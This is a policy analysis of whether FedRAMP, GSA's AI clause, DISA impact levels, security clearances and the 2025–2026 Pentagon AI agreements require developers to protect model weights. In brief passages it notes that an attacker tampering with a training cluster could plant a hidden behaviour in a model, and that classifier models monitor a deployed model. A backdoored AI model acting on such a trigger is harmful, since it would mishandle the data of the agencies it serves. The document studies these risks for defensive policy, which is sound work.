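Suppose a developer sells a chat service to a civilian agency and seeks its own Moderate authorization. The service runs on dedicated servers. Like OpenAI with its FedRAMP customers, the developer promises not to train on the agency's prompts. It trains its next model on a separate cluster. Which of these systems does an assessor examine?

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to include in its assessment every resource likely to handle federal customer data or affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that data. FedRAMP (2026) defines resources broadly, to include employees and policies as well as hardware and code. It defines customer data more narrowly, as what agencies and their users upload, store or otherwise supply, excluding account details and the usage statistics that the provider generates.

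FedRAMP introduced this rule in 2025 to replace its earlier guidance on the authorization boundary. When it proposed the change, FedRAMP explained that using the same term for its own assessment and for an agency's boundary had caused confusion, because the agency's boundary always includes extra parts of the agency's environment. Agencies still draw that wider boundary themselves. The provider decides what FedRAMP's assessment covers and documents its decision. Schellman, a firm that performs these assessments, tells providers that they can leave out a service that neither touches federal data nor could affect it, and that FedRAMP does not want them to spend money hardening it.

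FedRAMP's scope rule never mentions model weights or training clusters, so several of the answers below are inferences from its general test.

| Part of the developer's operation | Inside the assessment? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Servers that answer the agency's prompts | Yes | They handle the agency's data |
| Weights loaded on those servers | Almost certainly | Tampering with them could corrupt or expose the data |
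| Storage from which the servers fetch the weights | Probably | A tampered file there would reach the service |
| Checkpoints and spare copies elsewhere | Probably not | They have no connection to the data |
| Training cluster | Unclear, and easy to leave out | It never receives the data, but shapes the model that does |
| Code that runs the service | Yes | It handles the data |
| Research code for future models | Probably not | The service doesn't use it |
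| Laptops of staff who administer the service | Probably | Their access could expose the data |
| Researchers' laptops | Probably not | They have no access to the service |
| Chat app installed on officials' computers | Usually not | FedRAMP excludes most software installed on agency systems |

The training cluster is the hardest case to scope. An attacker who interferes with training could plant a hidden behavior that makes the finished model mishandle an agency's documents months later. The cluster can therefore arguably affect the integrity of customer data and belongs in scope. But the rule covers only resources "likely" to have such an effect, which FedRAMP defines as "a reasonable degree of probability based on context." A developer could reply that it tests every model before release and that such sabotage is improbable. It would be making that argument about its own scope to an assessor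 it pays, and nothing in FedRAMP's scope rule would settle the question.

Even for weights inside the authorization boundary, the assessment is designed to protect customer data rather than to prevent weight theft. General controls, such as limiting who can log in to a production server and recording what they do there, help against both. But an intruder who copies the weights and leaves the agency's prompts alone has not harmed the confidentiality, integrity or availability of customer data. The assessor therefore has little reason to ask how many employees could copy the weights, or how long it would take to transfer two terabytes out of the building. Those would be among the first questions from an assessor using RAND's scale.

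Incident reporting has the same gap. A provider must report an incident to FedRAMP if it affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. The 2026 rules narrowed this duty, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that providers no longer have to report a merely potential loss. If a foreign intelligence service copied an unreleased model from the research cluster, the developer would have no duty under FedRAMP to tell anyone. The developer would have to report a theft from the government servers only if the intruder had probably also reached the agency's data. That is likely in practice, but it would depend on the developer's own reading of the evidence.

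An agency can ask a developer for more than FedRAMP authorization covers. FedRAMP lets a provider attach a supplement about systems outside the assessment, as long as it clearly marks them as uncertified. A developer could use the supplement to describe how it protects its training cluster. But the supplement is voluntary and nobody certifies its contents, so a binding duty to protect the weights would have to come from a contract. FedRAMP reminds providers that a contract with a particular agency may require them to protect additional data.

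### GSA's contract clause for AI

GSA tried to write standard AI contract terms in 2026, publishing a first draft on March 6 and giving industry two weeks to comment. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) reported that GSA planned to add the terms to every new and existing contract on its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalog of pre-negotiated deals through which agencies buy much of their software.

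The draft's data terms went further than FedRAMP. GSA defined government data as all inputs to and outputs from the AI system, including logs, metadata and synthetic data. The definition excluded technical figures such as token counts if they contained no government data and revealed nothing about how the government used the system. The government would own all of its inputs and any custom developments made to a model, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trade and industry groups warn of risks* (2026). Owning custom developments could have made some specially trained weights government property, though not the underlying general model.

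The loudest objections were to terms unrelated to security, which required vendors to license their systems for any lawful purpose and to follow "unbiased AI principles." In joint comments with three other civil society groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) warned that these terms would force vendors to remove safeguards and deter responsible companies from selling to the government. EFF accepted the use of purchasing power for security, writing in a post about the same draft that governments should withhold money from "shady contractors with inadequate security systems." Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, thought that GSA had identified a real governance problem but gone too far in addressing it.

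GSA issued a second draft on June 17 under a narrower title, "Basic Safeguarding of Data Within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems." It dropped the demand to permit use for all lawful purposes and added protections for government data, which EPIC, a privacy group that had signed the joint comments, considered substantial improvements. The draft drew more than 75 comments. The largest companies were now mainly worried about who would have to comply, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

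Companies' objections to the clause bear on any future term about weight security. Palantir, which sells platforms that run other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for models outside its control. A coalition of contractors similarly argued that a company operating somebody else's model cannot stop the model's developer from having staff review content. Nvidia noted that some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, never see government data and have no relationship with the government. If the clause flowed down to them, it argued, they could not comply, and agencies would lose access to their models. Palantir's objection would apply to a weight-security clause whenever an agency bought a frontier model through a reseller or cloud provider. An exemption would easily meet Nvidia's objection, since there is no point in guarding weights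 that anyone can download.

GSA issued the final text as a deviation around the start of October, and it became mandatory on October 19, about seven months after the first draft. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reported that the final text dropped the list of unbiased AI principles. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity, though agencies can still ask for documents about the principles and test models for "unsolicited ideological content." EFF's legal director said nobody could be sure what that phrase meant. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but thought several terms could still keep technology companies out of the federal market.

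The final clause protects information about how the government uses an AI system, as well as the documents that officials upload. It applies a test much like one that Tillipman had proposed to GSA in July. The test is whether the information is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could work that out from many records even if no single record shows it. FedRAMP's definition of customer data excludes most of these usage records. The clause also gives agencies notice of model changes, access to the successor model and a right to run their own tests. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends the same combination to private buyers. These rights help an agency judge a model's answers, but an agency would learn very little from them about who can copy the weights.

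None of the objections Will reported concerned a duty to protect weights from theft. Companies contested the clause in detail for seven months, so the lack of such an objection is fairly good evidence that GSA never asked for that duty. Formal rulemaking continues, and GSA could still add security terms there. It would also have to answer Palantir's claim that it has no independent authority to issue a government-wide rule.

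## What does approval for classified networks add?

FedRAMP covers unclassified work. Before a frontier model can run on a classified network, officials must approve the cloud service, the people who operate it and the building that houses the servers. These checks are much stricter than FedRAMP's, and several of them would hinder a state attacker trying to copy model weights. Most of the checks apply to the company that hosts the model, which often isn't its developer.

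### The Pentagon's Impact Levels

The Pentagon assigns each cloud system an Impact Level (IL) according to the sensitivity of its data and the harm a breach could cause. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the military's shared networks, sets the requirements for each level. Its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines four levels.

| Level | Information | FedRAMP baseline | Separation | Staff with access |
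|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public and other low-sensitivity data | Moderate | Shared commercial cloud allowed | Any nationality |
| IL4 | CUI | Moderate, plus Pentagon controls | Strong virtual separation from other customers | US citizens, permanent residents and other "US persons" |
| IL5 | CUI needing more protection; unclassified national security systems | High, plus Pentagon controls | Physical separation from customers outside the federal government | Same as IL4 |
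| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | High, plus controls for classified systems | Closed, dedicated infrastructure in an approved facility | US citizens with background investigations |

Like FedRAMP's levels, the Pentagon's impact levels (ILs) depend on the data, not the model. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, operates at IL5. More than 1.3 million personnel had used it by May 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026).

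News reports and Pentagon announcements also mention an IL7, which DISA's guide does not define. The guide stops at Secret, and other policies cover more sensitive missions. DISA issued a newer edition in December 2025 that still ends at IL6, according to *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026) by Knox Systems, which sells access to an authorized cloud.

Journalists have described IL7 in different ways. DefenseScoop said it covers top secret and other highly sensitive information, while the German broadcaster DW put both IL6 and IL7 at Secret or below. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) called IL7 "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. Breaking Defense's reading is probably the best, since IL6 already covers Secret. The label therefore indicates how sensitive the data is, but nobody outside the government can look up a list of IL7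 requirements and check a company against it.

### How a model gets onto a classified network

A cloud company that wants to offer a frontier model for Secret work in its own data center first needs a contract. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets defense contractors, will clear the company's facility only if a contract calls for access to classified information. The buying agency records that need on Form DD-254. DISA therefore considers that a provider cannot get IL6 approval before it wins a contract, unless it already runs the service from a cleared facility. For unclassified commercial clouds, by contrast, a provider usually needs its authorization, or evidence that it can get one, before the Pentagon awards the contract.

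This arrangement favors companies that already do classified work. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle hold the Pentagon's main cloud contract, which covers work up to Top Secret. A developer without a classified cloud can reach the same users much sooner by putting its model on one of these companies' clouds.

The cloud service then goes through the Risk Management Framework, the Pentagon's process for deciding whether a system is safe enough to use. Officials categorize the information, select security controls, have them tested and decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs. For an IL6 service in a company's own data center, an independent assessor does the testing, and DISA and DCSA jointly review the results.

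If the results are good enough, DISA grants a provisional authorization, which covers one cloud service, not the whole company. A military organization that wants to use the model for a mission must still issue its own authorization to operate, for its own data and purpose. DISA can revoke the provisional authorization if the provider stops meeting its security duties, although it regards this as an extreme measure.

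Intelligence agencies follow a parallel process under Intelligence Community Directive 503 (ICD 503), which also ends with an official accepting the risk. Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) reported that the company used this process for its Top Secret cloud.

For weight security, the most important difference from FedRAMP is separation from the internet. DISA requires an IL6 service to be a "closed self-contained environment" that contains its own processing, storage and management systems. Users reach it through SIPRNet, the military's Secret network, or through other approved circuits. The provider's administrators must log in with SIPRNet credentials. Microsoft's classified clouds have their own data centers, US-citizen staff and fiber connections, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Top Secret Azure Cloud for Feds* (2021). An attacker who breaks into Microsoft's commercial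 cloud should find no network path to the weights in the classified one.

### Carrying updates across the gap

A closed network can't download a new model from the developer. Staff usually bring files in on approved storage media or through a device that lets data travel in only one direction. They scan the files, then install and test the model inside the network. A one-way device also makes theft harder, because an intruder who reaches the weights can't send them out through it.

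The air gap does not protect a model before it arrives. If an attacker tampers with the weights on the developer's network, staff may carry the altered model into the enclave. They can compare digital fingerprints to confirm that they received the file the developer sent, but this would not reveal a change made before the developer took the fingerprint. The classified system therefore still depends on the security of the developer's unclassified network.

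Updates to classified clouds have become faster, though not consistently. OpenAI released GPT-4o to the public in May 2024, and Microsoft gained authorization to offer it for Top Secret work in January 2025, about eight months later. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and Phillips (2026), a Microsoft executive, announced its arrival in the company's Secret and Top Secret clouds on January 15, about a month later. A product roadmap by Sanfilippo (2024), updated in August 2026, still listed GPT-5.2 for those clouds. By September, the newer GPT-5.6 models had reached Microsoft's unclassified government cloud, according to Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models*.

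This delay leaves agencies with weaker tools. It also makes the enclave a less attractive target, because a thief might steal a model that is several versions old.

### Clearances and foreign ownership

The rules for companies that handle classified information come from the National Industrial Security Program, which DCSA administers for the Pentagon. Companies and individuals need separate clearances.

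A facility clearance is a finding that a company is eligible for access to classified information. It concerns the company's management and ownership as well as its buildings. DISA expects a provider seeking IL6 approval to have cleared senior executives and cleared staff running the service, or to show that it can meet those requirements.

DCSA also checks for foreign ownership, control or influence, meaning whether a foreign shareholder, lender or director could gain access to classified information or interfere with classified work. If so, the company may have to shut that party out of classified matters or accept government-approved US citizens on its board. A developer with large foreign investors could face such terms. They would be meant to protect the classified work, but DCSA would not assess how well the developer guards its commercial models.

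DISA adds its own ownership check. A cloud provider that expects a change of ownership must notify officials six months ahead, so that they can review the authorization and agencies have time to move their data. The same check applies to any cloud on which the provider built its service. It does not appear to cover a developer that only supplies a model to the provider.

Personnel clearances depend on what each person can access. At IL6, the provider's staff need at least the investigation for a Secret clearance, and a more thorough one if their jobs could affect systems across the government. Cleaners and maintenance workers who enter the server rooms need an investigation or an escort. These checks are a real obstacle to a state attacker who hopes to place or recruit an insider, and few commercial AI companies apply similar checks to their whole staff.

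A facility clearance doesn't extend these protections to everything the company owns. Some cleared companies keep no classified material on their own premises, and their employees do classified work at government sites or in another contractor's cleared building. A developer could get a clearance this way while its offices and training clusters remained ordinary commercial sites. It would have to run a program to detect insider threats, but that program is meant to protect classified information, so it might not cover an uncleared researcher who can copy unreleased weights.

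### Who carries the obligations in practice?

Claude reached classified users through two other companies. In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that Claude 3 and 3.5 were available in Palantir's software on Amazon's cloud. Palantir hosted the models in its IL6-accredited environment, which Amazon supported. The announcement said that Palantir and Amazon had IL6 accreditation but mentioned none for Anthropic. According to Anthropic, agencies were also using the specialized Claude Gov models on Amazon's infrastructure by July 2025.

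OpenAI's models reached classified networks in a similar way, through Microsoft. Phillips (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*, reported that DISA had approved the service for IL6 that February, shortly after the Top Secret authorization. Both approvals are for Microsoft's service. Microsoft says that officials' prompts and the models' answers stay inside the Top Secret cloud and that OpenAI cannot see them. OpenAI therefore doesn't need cleared staff for the service to work. It mainly supplies the model weights, which Microsoft guards.

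Microsoft had permission to offer OpenAI's models in classified settings more than a year before the Pentagon's 2026 deals with AI companies. This contradicts a common account, given in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026), that Claude was the only AI tool permitted there before those deals. DefenseScoop made the narrower claim that, of the first companies on GenAI.mil, only Anthropic had models in the Pentagon's classified workflows at the time. That claim is consistent with Microsoft's permission, because an authorized service may have few users.

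A direct agreement gives the developer a larger role. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes the company's February deal with the Pentagon for classified use. OpenAI runs and updates the safety software around the model. Its cleared engineers help the government use the model, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. Those employees had to pass background investigations, and OpenAI probably needs a facility clearance to employ them in this work.

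The agreement also limits the model to the cloud and keeps it off "edge devices", such as computers on board a vehicle or weapon. OpenAI said this was to prevent use in autonomous weapons. The limit also helps protect the weights, because no copy is on equipment that an enemy could capture in the field. But the published terms include no requirements for how OpenAI must protect the weights on its own network.

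| Requirement | Cloud host | Integrator, such as Palantir | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional authorization | Yes | Yes, for a cloud service it offers | Only if it offers the cloud service |
| Facility clearance | Yes | Yes, if it handles classified information | Only if its own staff need classified access |
| Personnel clearances | Staff who run the service | Staff with access | Staff who work inside the enclave |
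| Foreign-ownership review | Yes | Yes, as part of its clearance | Only as part of a clearance |
| Isolation from the internet | Classified cloud | Classified environment | Not its commercial or research networks |

DISA does pass requirements down a chain of suppliers. If one company's software service runs on a second company's cloud in a third company's data center, DISA's guide applies to all three, and the lead contractor is responsible for the others. These requirements could bind a developer that operates part of the service, but it is much less clear that they bind one that only licenses its model weights to the host.

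DISA would examine more of a developer's organization if the developer were also the cloud provider. It treats the provider's organization, including its corporate network, facilities and security policies, as part of the authorization boundary because the cloud service inherits their weaknesses. This could apply to Google, which trains models and sells cloud services to the Pentagon. Even then, a separate research cluster might fall outside the assessment, as with FedRAMP.

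### Eight agreements in May 2026

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. Its first release that morning listed seven companies, as did SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon's technology office added Oracle hours later, bringing the total to eight. The Washington Examiner's headline said six, but its article added Google as a seventh.

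The correct count is eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which had merged with xAI earlier in the year. The current text of the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists all eight, as does the *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Warren's office. Anthropic was not among them because of its dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses.

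The eight agreements did not mean that all the companies' models were ready for use. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already on contract and others were still finalizing details. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all of them had full authorization for classified networks. The Pentagon did not publish deployment dates or payment amounts. SiliconANGLE reported that it was unclear which products the agreements covered and that Reflection had not yet announced a commercial product.

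The Pentagon has made no security conditions public either. In its release, it promises "secure frontier AI capabilities" at IL6 and IL7 but doesn't explain what a company must do to provide them. The usual rules for classified systems presumably apply to the deployed services. The agreements might contain further terms, possibly on model weights, but outsiders can't tell. Senator Warren's office complained in July about how little the Pentagon had disclosed to Congress and the public about its use of these tools.

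A rule requiring suppliers to keep model weights secret would have suited only some of the eight. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he had sought both open-source and proprietary models, along with infrastructure companies. An open model's weights are public, but a classified network can still keep the prompts secret and protect the installed copy from tampering.

### A faster route to a clearance

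A new supplier, such as a startup, may need classified briefings to understand what the military wants, but it cannot get the clearance to attend them without a classified contract.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced a way around this in September 2026. According to *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (Vincent, 2026), DIU would invite companies in a chosen technology area to submit product information, such as a roadmap. Approved companies would receive a low-cost prototype contract, which would give DCSA a reason to consider them for a facility clearance. If DCSA found a company eligible, DIU would hold the clearance for it, probably for more than a year.

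DCSA would still make the final decision. It now processes a startup's facility, personnel and infrastructure requirements at the same time instead of one after another, and uses AI and automation to sort cases. Its chief operating officer, Blake Moore, said clearances for startups now take between a fifth and a sixth of the previous time. He did not give the number of days, so the time saved is hard to judge.

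The plan would mainly help smaller AI companies, since the largest developers can already reach classified users through their own contracts or an established host. It could still improve security, because startups seeking clearance undergo a foreign-ownership review they might otherwise never face, and cleared executives can receive classified warnings about states trying to steal from their companies. But officials presenting the plan described it as a way to remove compliance barriers, and Vincent's report mentions no new condition on how applicants protect their models.

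### The copy inside the enclave

A state attacker who wants model weights from a classified cloud has to recruit a cleared insider, tamper with equipment before it arrives or find a way across the air gap. The attacker must then move terabytes out of a closed network. Old hardware offers little help, because at IL6 sites on Pentagon premises, DISA forbids providers to reuse storage devices at a lower classification, and they must make the data irretrievable before disposal.

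Cleared insiders remain a weakness. Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira both held Top Secret clearances when they took the classified documents they leaked in 2013 and 2023. Stealing a frontier model would involve far more data than either leak, but a state could give an insider it recruited equipment and training that neither man had. DISA also doesn't rate IL6 against particular tiers of attacker, so IL6 approval doesn't correspond directly to one of RAND's security levels.

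Some of the strongest protections apply to the government's data and protect the weights only indirectly. For example, DISA wants stored Pentagon data encrypted with keys that only the Pentagon controls, but it defines that data as what Pentagon users create or place in the service. A developer's general-purpose weights don't easily fit that definition. But if the Pentagon trained a model further on classified documents, the model might reproduce parts of them, so officials would probably have to treat its weights as classified wherever they were stored.

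Running a copy of an ordinary commercial model on a classified network does not make the model classified. An engineer needs a clearance to install the model there, but a colleague at the developer's office can copy the same file without one.

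## What did the 2025 defense AI contracts require?

Only a contract could create a duty to protect the copies of a model outside the classified cloud. The Pentagon had a chance to impose that duty in 2025, when it made agreements directly with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI under which almost every term was negotiable. Contract documents that came out a year later describe the companies' work in some detail. The public parts contain little about security, and no publicly reported term covers a developer's own weights, training systems or research staff.

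### The awards and the money behind them

The Pentagon announced OpenAI's award in June 2025. OpenAI was already working with the Air Force Research Laboratory, Los Alamos National Laboratory and several civilian agencies (Breaking Defense, 2025). On July 14, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) added Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each of the four awards had a $200 million ceiling, and CDAO wanted the companies to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out multi-step tasks, for a variety of military missions (CDAO, 2025).

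xAI's award is hard to find in official records. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google Public Sector and a San Francisco company named AIQ Phase, with no mention of xAI. The date and sum match CDAO's announcement, so AIQ Phase evidently signed for xAI.

A ceiling is the most that the Pentagon may pay under an agreement, not an amount it has promised. Many accounts did not make this difference clear. *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) refers to a "$200 million-ceiling contract" in the text but omits the word "ceiling" from the headline. When it made the awards, the Pentagon legally committed $1,999,998 to each company, or about one percent of the ceiling. Its commitments to the four companies totaled roughly $8 million, against combined ceilings of $800 million.

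By March 31, 2026, an amendment had extended OpenAI's agreement by a year, to June 15, 2027, and raised its recorded value by one dollar, according to *HQ08832590012* on HigherGov, a website that compiles federal contract records. HigherGov's pages for Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*), Google (*HQ08832590013*) and xAI (*HQ08832590015*) date from August 2025 and list the original sum and an end date of July 14, 2027. The official notices gave July 2026 as the estimated completion date, but Anthropic described its agreement from the start as lasting two years.

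These records may understate what the Pentagon has spent, because it does not keep every contract public. Poulson reported in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that officials had deleted the public records of roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts. A defense official cited national security exceptions in the FAR to justify the deletion. Still, the recorded sums are small even compared with OpenAI's other government work. In October 2025, US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, awarded the company a one-year agreement for AI platform training. HigherGov lists it at $3.5 million, more than the recorded commitment under OpenAI's $200 million award. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson called the Cyber Command agreement the company's largest public payout from the federal government.

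The gap between the ceiling and the commitment weakened a company's incentive to accept an expensive security condition. The two million dollars committed would not pay for much of the work needed to protect a frontier developer against a state attacker. A company might still accept such a condition in the hope of receiving the rest of the money or winning larger contracts later.

CDAO's press release mentioned no security conditions, but press releases rarely list contract terms, so the contracts may still have included some. DefenseScoop reported that CDAO was not fully open about whether and how it had vetted the four companies' models for safe use before awarding the contracts.

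The agreements did not govern all of the Pentagon's use of these companies' models. The same release listed other ways for military staff to reach commercial models, including the Maven Smart System, a military data platform, and an Army service powered by the company Ask Sage. The Pentagon's use of Claude through Palantir was separate from the $200 million program, under which it analyzed imagery and other intelligence data, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). A security term in Anthropic's 2025 agreement would not automatically have applied to Palantir's purchase of the same model.

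### How the contract texts came out

For more than a year, outsiders knew the agreements mainly through announcements. Then the news organization The Intercept sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped with the lawsuit and posted the resulting documents on its website. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published on September 8, 2026, described more than 400 pages of original agreements and later amendments.

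The government had heavily redacted many of those pages. The collection included only one document on using a model across classified networks, OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026. The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

A security term could therefore be missing from public view because nobody wrote it, because the government redacted it, or because it is in an unreleased document. The Intercept's reporters were mainly interested in military uses of AI and the companies' ties to the Pentagon, so they may have left out a clause about access to servers. The fact that they didn't mention a subject is weak evidence that the documents don't cover it.

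### What all four companies agreed to do

The companies agreed to build prototypes that would improve "military advantage" or "military utility", or "enhance military decision making". Possible uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to combat. All four agreements also provided for repeatedly refining frontier models for work such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, so the Pentagon was buying engineering work as well as access to finished models.

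Under an information-sharing provision, the Pentagon could give the companies datasets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on its missions and the threats it faced, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would give the Pentagon access to their best language models, comment on its AI strategy, and brief officials on how their models performed and where the technology was heading. Google was also to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI. The briefings could take place in classified or unclassified settings.

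This exchange could help a developer defend itself, because the Pentagon knows more than any company about foreign intelligence services. But the threat briefings were reportedly meant to inform how technology was developed, released and used on military problems. A briefing also doesn't require a developer to act. A developer could learn that a particular state was trying to steal its weights and still decide that the necessary protections were too expensive.

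Risk forecasting comes closer to security. The companies would predict what could go wrong with their next models or features, so that the Pentagon could avoid "strategic surprise" and reduce the risks. They would also hold "threat ideation" exercises to think up possible dangers. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join tabletop exercises, which simulate realistic situations through discussion.

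A forecast under this provision could cover the theft of a future model's weights, and a tabletop exercise could rehearse the response. Either could help officials learn what an enemy could do with a stolen model before a theft happened. However, none of the reported language mentions theft, and a forecast is a weaker tool than an inspection. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products, and she wanted independent assessments instead. Her objection is particularly strong for weight security, because a frank forecast would require a developer to describe its own weaknesses to a customer.

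The table compares the four agreements.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | June 2025 | July 14, 2025 | July 14, 2025 | July 14, 2025 |
| Ceiling | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Recorded commitment | About $2 million (March 2026) | About $2 million (August 2025) | About $2 million (August 2025) | About $2 million (August 2025) |
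| Recorded end date | June 15, 2027 | July 14, 2027 | July 14, 2027 | July 14, 2027 |
| Prototypes, information sharing, risk forecasting and tabletop exercises | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reported tasks particular to the company | Refining "mission models"; engineers placed with the military | None reported | Seminars on responsible AI; briefings on adversaries' use of AI | None reported |
| Terms for use across classified networks | Released with redactions | Company refused to sign | Agreed but not released | Agreed but not released |
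| "System Oversight" section | Fully redacted | None reported | None in released documents | None in released documents |
| Term on the developer's own weights | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

### Security terms in the public record

The clearest security requirement depends on where the military uses a model. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, according to DefenseScoop (2026). It operates at Impact Level 5, so OpenAI's service there has to meet that level. Classified networks have stricter requirements, and both sets of requirements apply only to the delivered system.

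Rules on data handling should be prominent in the contracts, because the Pentagon agreed to share information that a foreign intelligence service would want, including military test datasets and adoption plans. The Intercept reports what the companies could receive, but not how they had to store it, who could see it or when they had to delete it. The public record also does not show whether a developer may keep a model it has repeatedly refined with the Pentagon's data, or who must guard the resulting weights.

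Cyber-incident reporting is another gap. The DFARS supplies standard cybersecurity terms for ordinary defense contracts, including a duty to report certain incidents. An other transaction agreement includes those terms only if the parties write them in. Neither of The Intercept's articles on the documents mentions a DFARS clause or an incident-reporting duty in any of the four agreements. The agreements may still contain both, since an agreements officer can easily copy a standard clause. Even then, the DFARS duty concerns systems that hold or support protected defense information, so a theft from a separate commercial network might not trigger it.

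Company staff who attend classified briefings need security clearances. According to Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, some OpenAI employees would also receive clearances under the company's February 2026 deal with the Pentagon so they could check on the deployed systems. Researchers who never work on the Pentagon's system would not need one.

The public accounts of the contracts describe no term limiting foreign access. Such a term could bar foreign nationals from particular systems, restrict where a developer keeps its weights, or require notice before a foreign investor gains influence over the company. Separate rules for classified facilities address some of these issues, but only for companies that need a facility clearance.

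No reported term requires a developer to limit who can copy its weights, separate its training cluster from the internet, vet its researchers or tell the Pentagon about a theft of an unreleased model. The agreements may still include such terms, because the government withheld descriptions of added tasks on grounds of military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. A detailed account of how a developer guards its weights would help an attacker and would qualify for withholding on both grounds.

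The redactions provide modest evidence that the released documents contain no separate section on securing model weights. In OpenAI's amendments, the government removed the text of at least two sections but left their headings visible. If it had treated a section on weight security the same way, the heading would probably still be visible and a reporter might have noticed it, but nobody has reported one. A short clause inside a broader section could still have been removed completely. This evidence also doesn't extend to the classified-network documents for Google and xAI, which remain unreleased.

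### OpenAI's disputed amendment

Later versions of the agreements added tasks, and the government redacted their descriptions. The amendment that attracted the most attention, P00003, expanded OpenAI's agreement in February 2026.

The copy the government released included work on "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on February 6, recorded their agreement to an expanded P00003. In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), OpenAI denied ever accepting the phrase "minimal refusal rates". A spokesperson said the released text appeared to be an earlier draft and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove the wording, which OpenAI had rejected.

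The government took longer to settle on an account. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A Department of Justice lawyer first confirmed that the released version was the signed one, but withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days afterward, the lawyer wrote that the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, without giving a date. A Pentagon spokesperson then said that the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The Intercept's broader article on the contracts refers to two documents with language of this kind, both of which the Pentagon and OpenAI call drafts.

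OpenAI and the Pentagon, the two parties that have the final text, now give the same account. It is plausible, because an agency can easily release the wrong file. But nobody outside has seen the correct version, and The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, had not received it by September. The phrase therefore shows what the Pentagon wanted at some stage, but is not good evidence of what OpenAI accepted.

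The section on mission models matters for security, whatever its final wording, because it concerned testing and refining models made for national security, which probably have their own weights. If such a model is trained to refuse fewer requests, a thief who copied it would start with a more compliant model. The advantage might be small, since anyone with a model's weights can retrain it, but a prudent buyer would still want to know where the developer keeps this version and who can access it. The February 27 amendment has the same heading, but the government redacted all the text beneath it.

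The episode also matters for enforcement, because a security term is useful only if officials know which version is in force. The officials who manage the agreement are not the lawyers in the records lawsuit, and they may have had the right document all along. Still, an outside inspector or a court would need a reliable answer much faster than The Intercept got one.

### The February 27 amendment

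On February 27, 2026, OpenAI signed the amendment that allowed the military to use its services across classified networks. The OpenAI engineers who help government staff with the system can work at combatant commands (the headquarters that direct military operations) and with forces in the field. These engineers need security clearances, which is a sensible protection because people who know both OpenAI's technology and the military's plans would be attractive recruits for a foreign intelligence service. The released text contains no reported limit on the engineers' access to OpenAI's own weights and research.

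The amendment also has a section titled "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. It probably concerns supervision of how the model behaves. That would fit the public accounts of the deal, in which the company runs classifiers, small models that monitor the main one and can block some of its actions. But the title is broad, and the section could cover other things, including the protection of weights.

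The Intercept found no such section in the released documents for Google and xAI. However, the government had not yet released those companies' terms for classified networks, which are needed for a fair comparison, so the released documents do not establish that OpenAI accepted more oversight than its competitors did.

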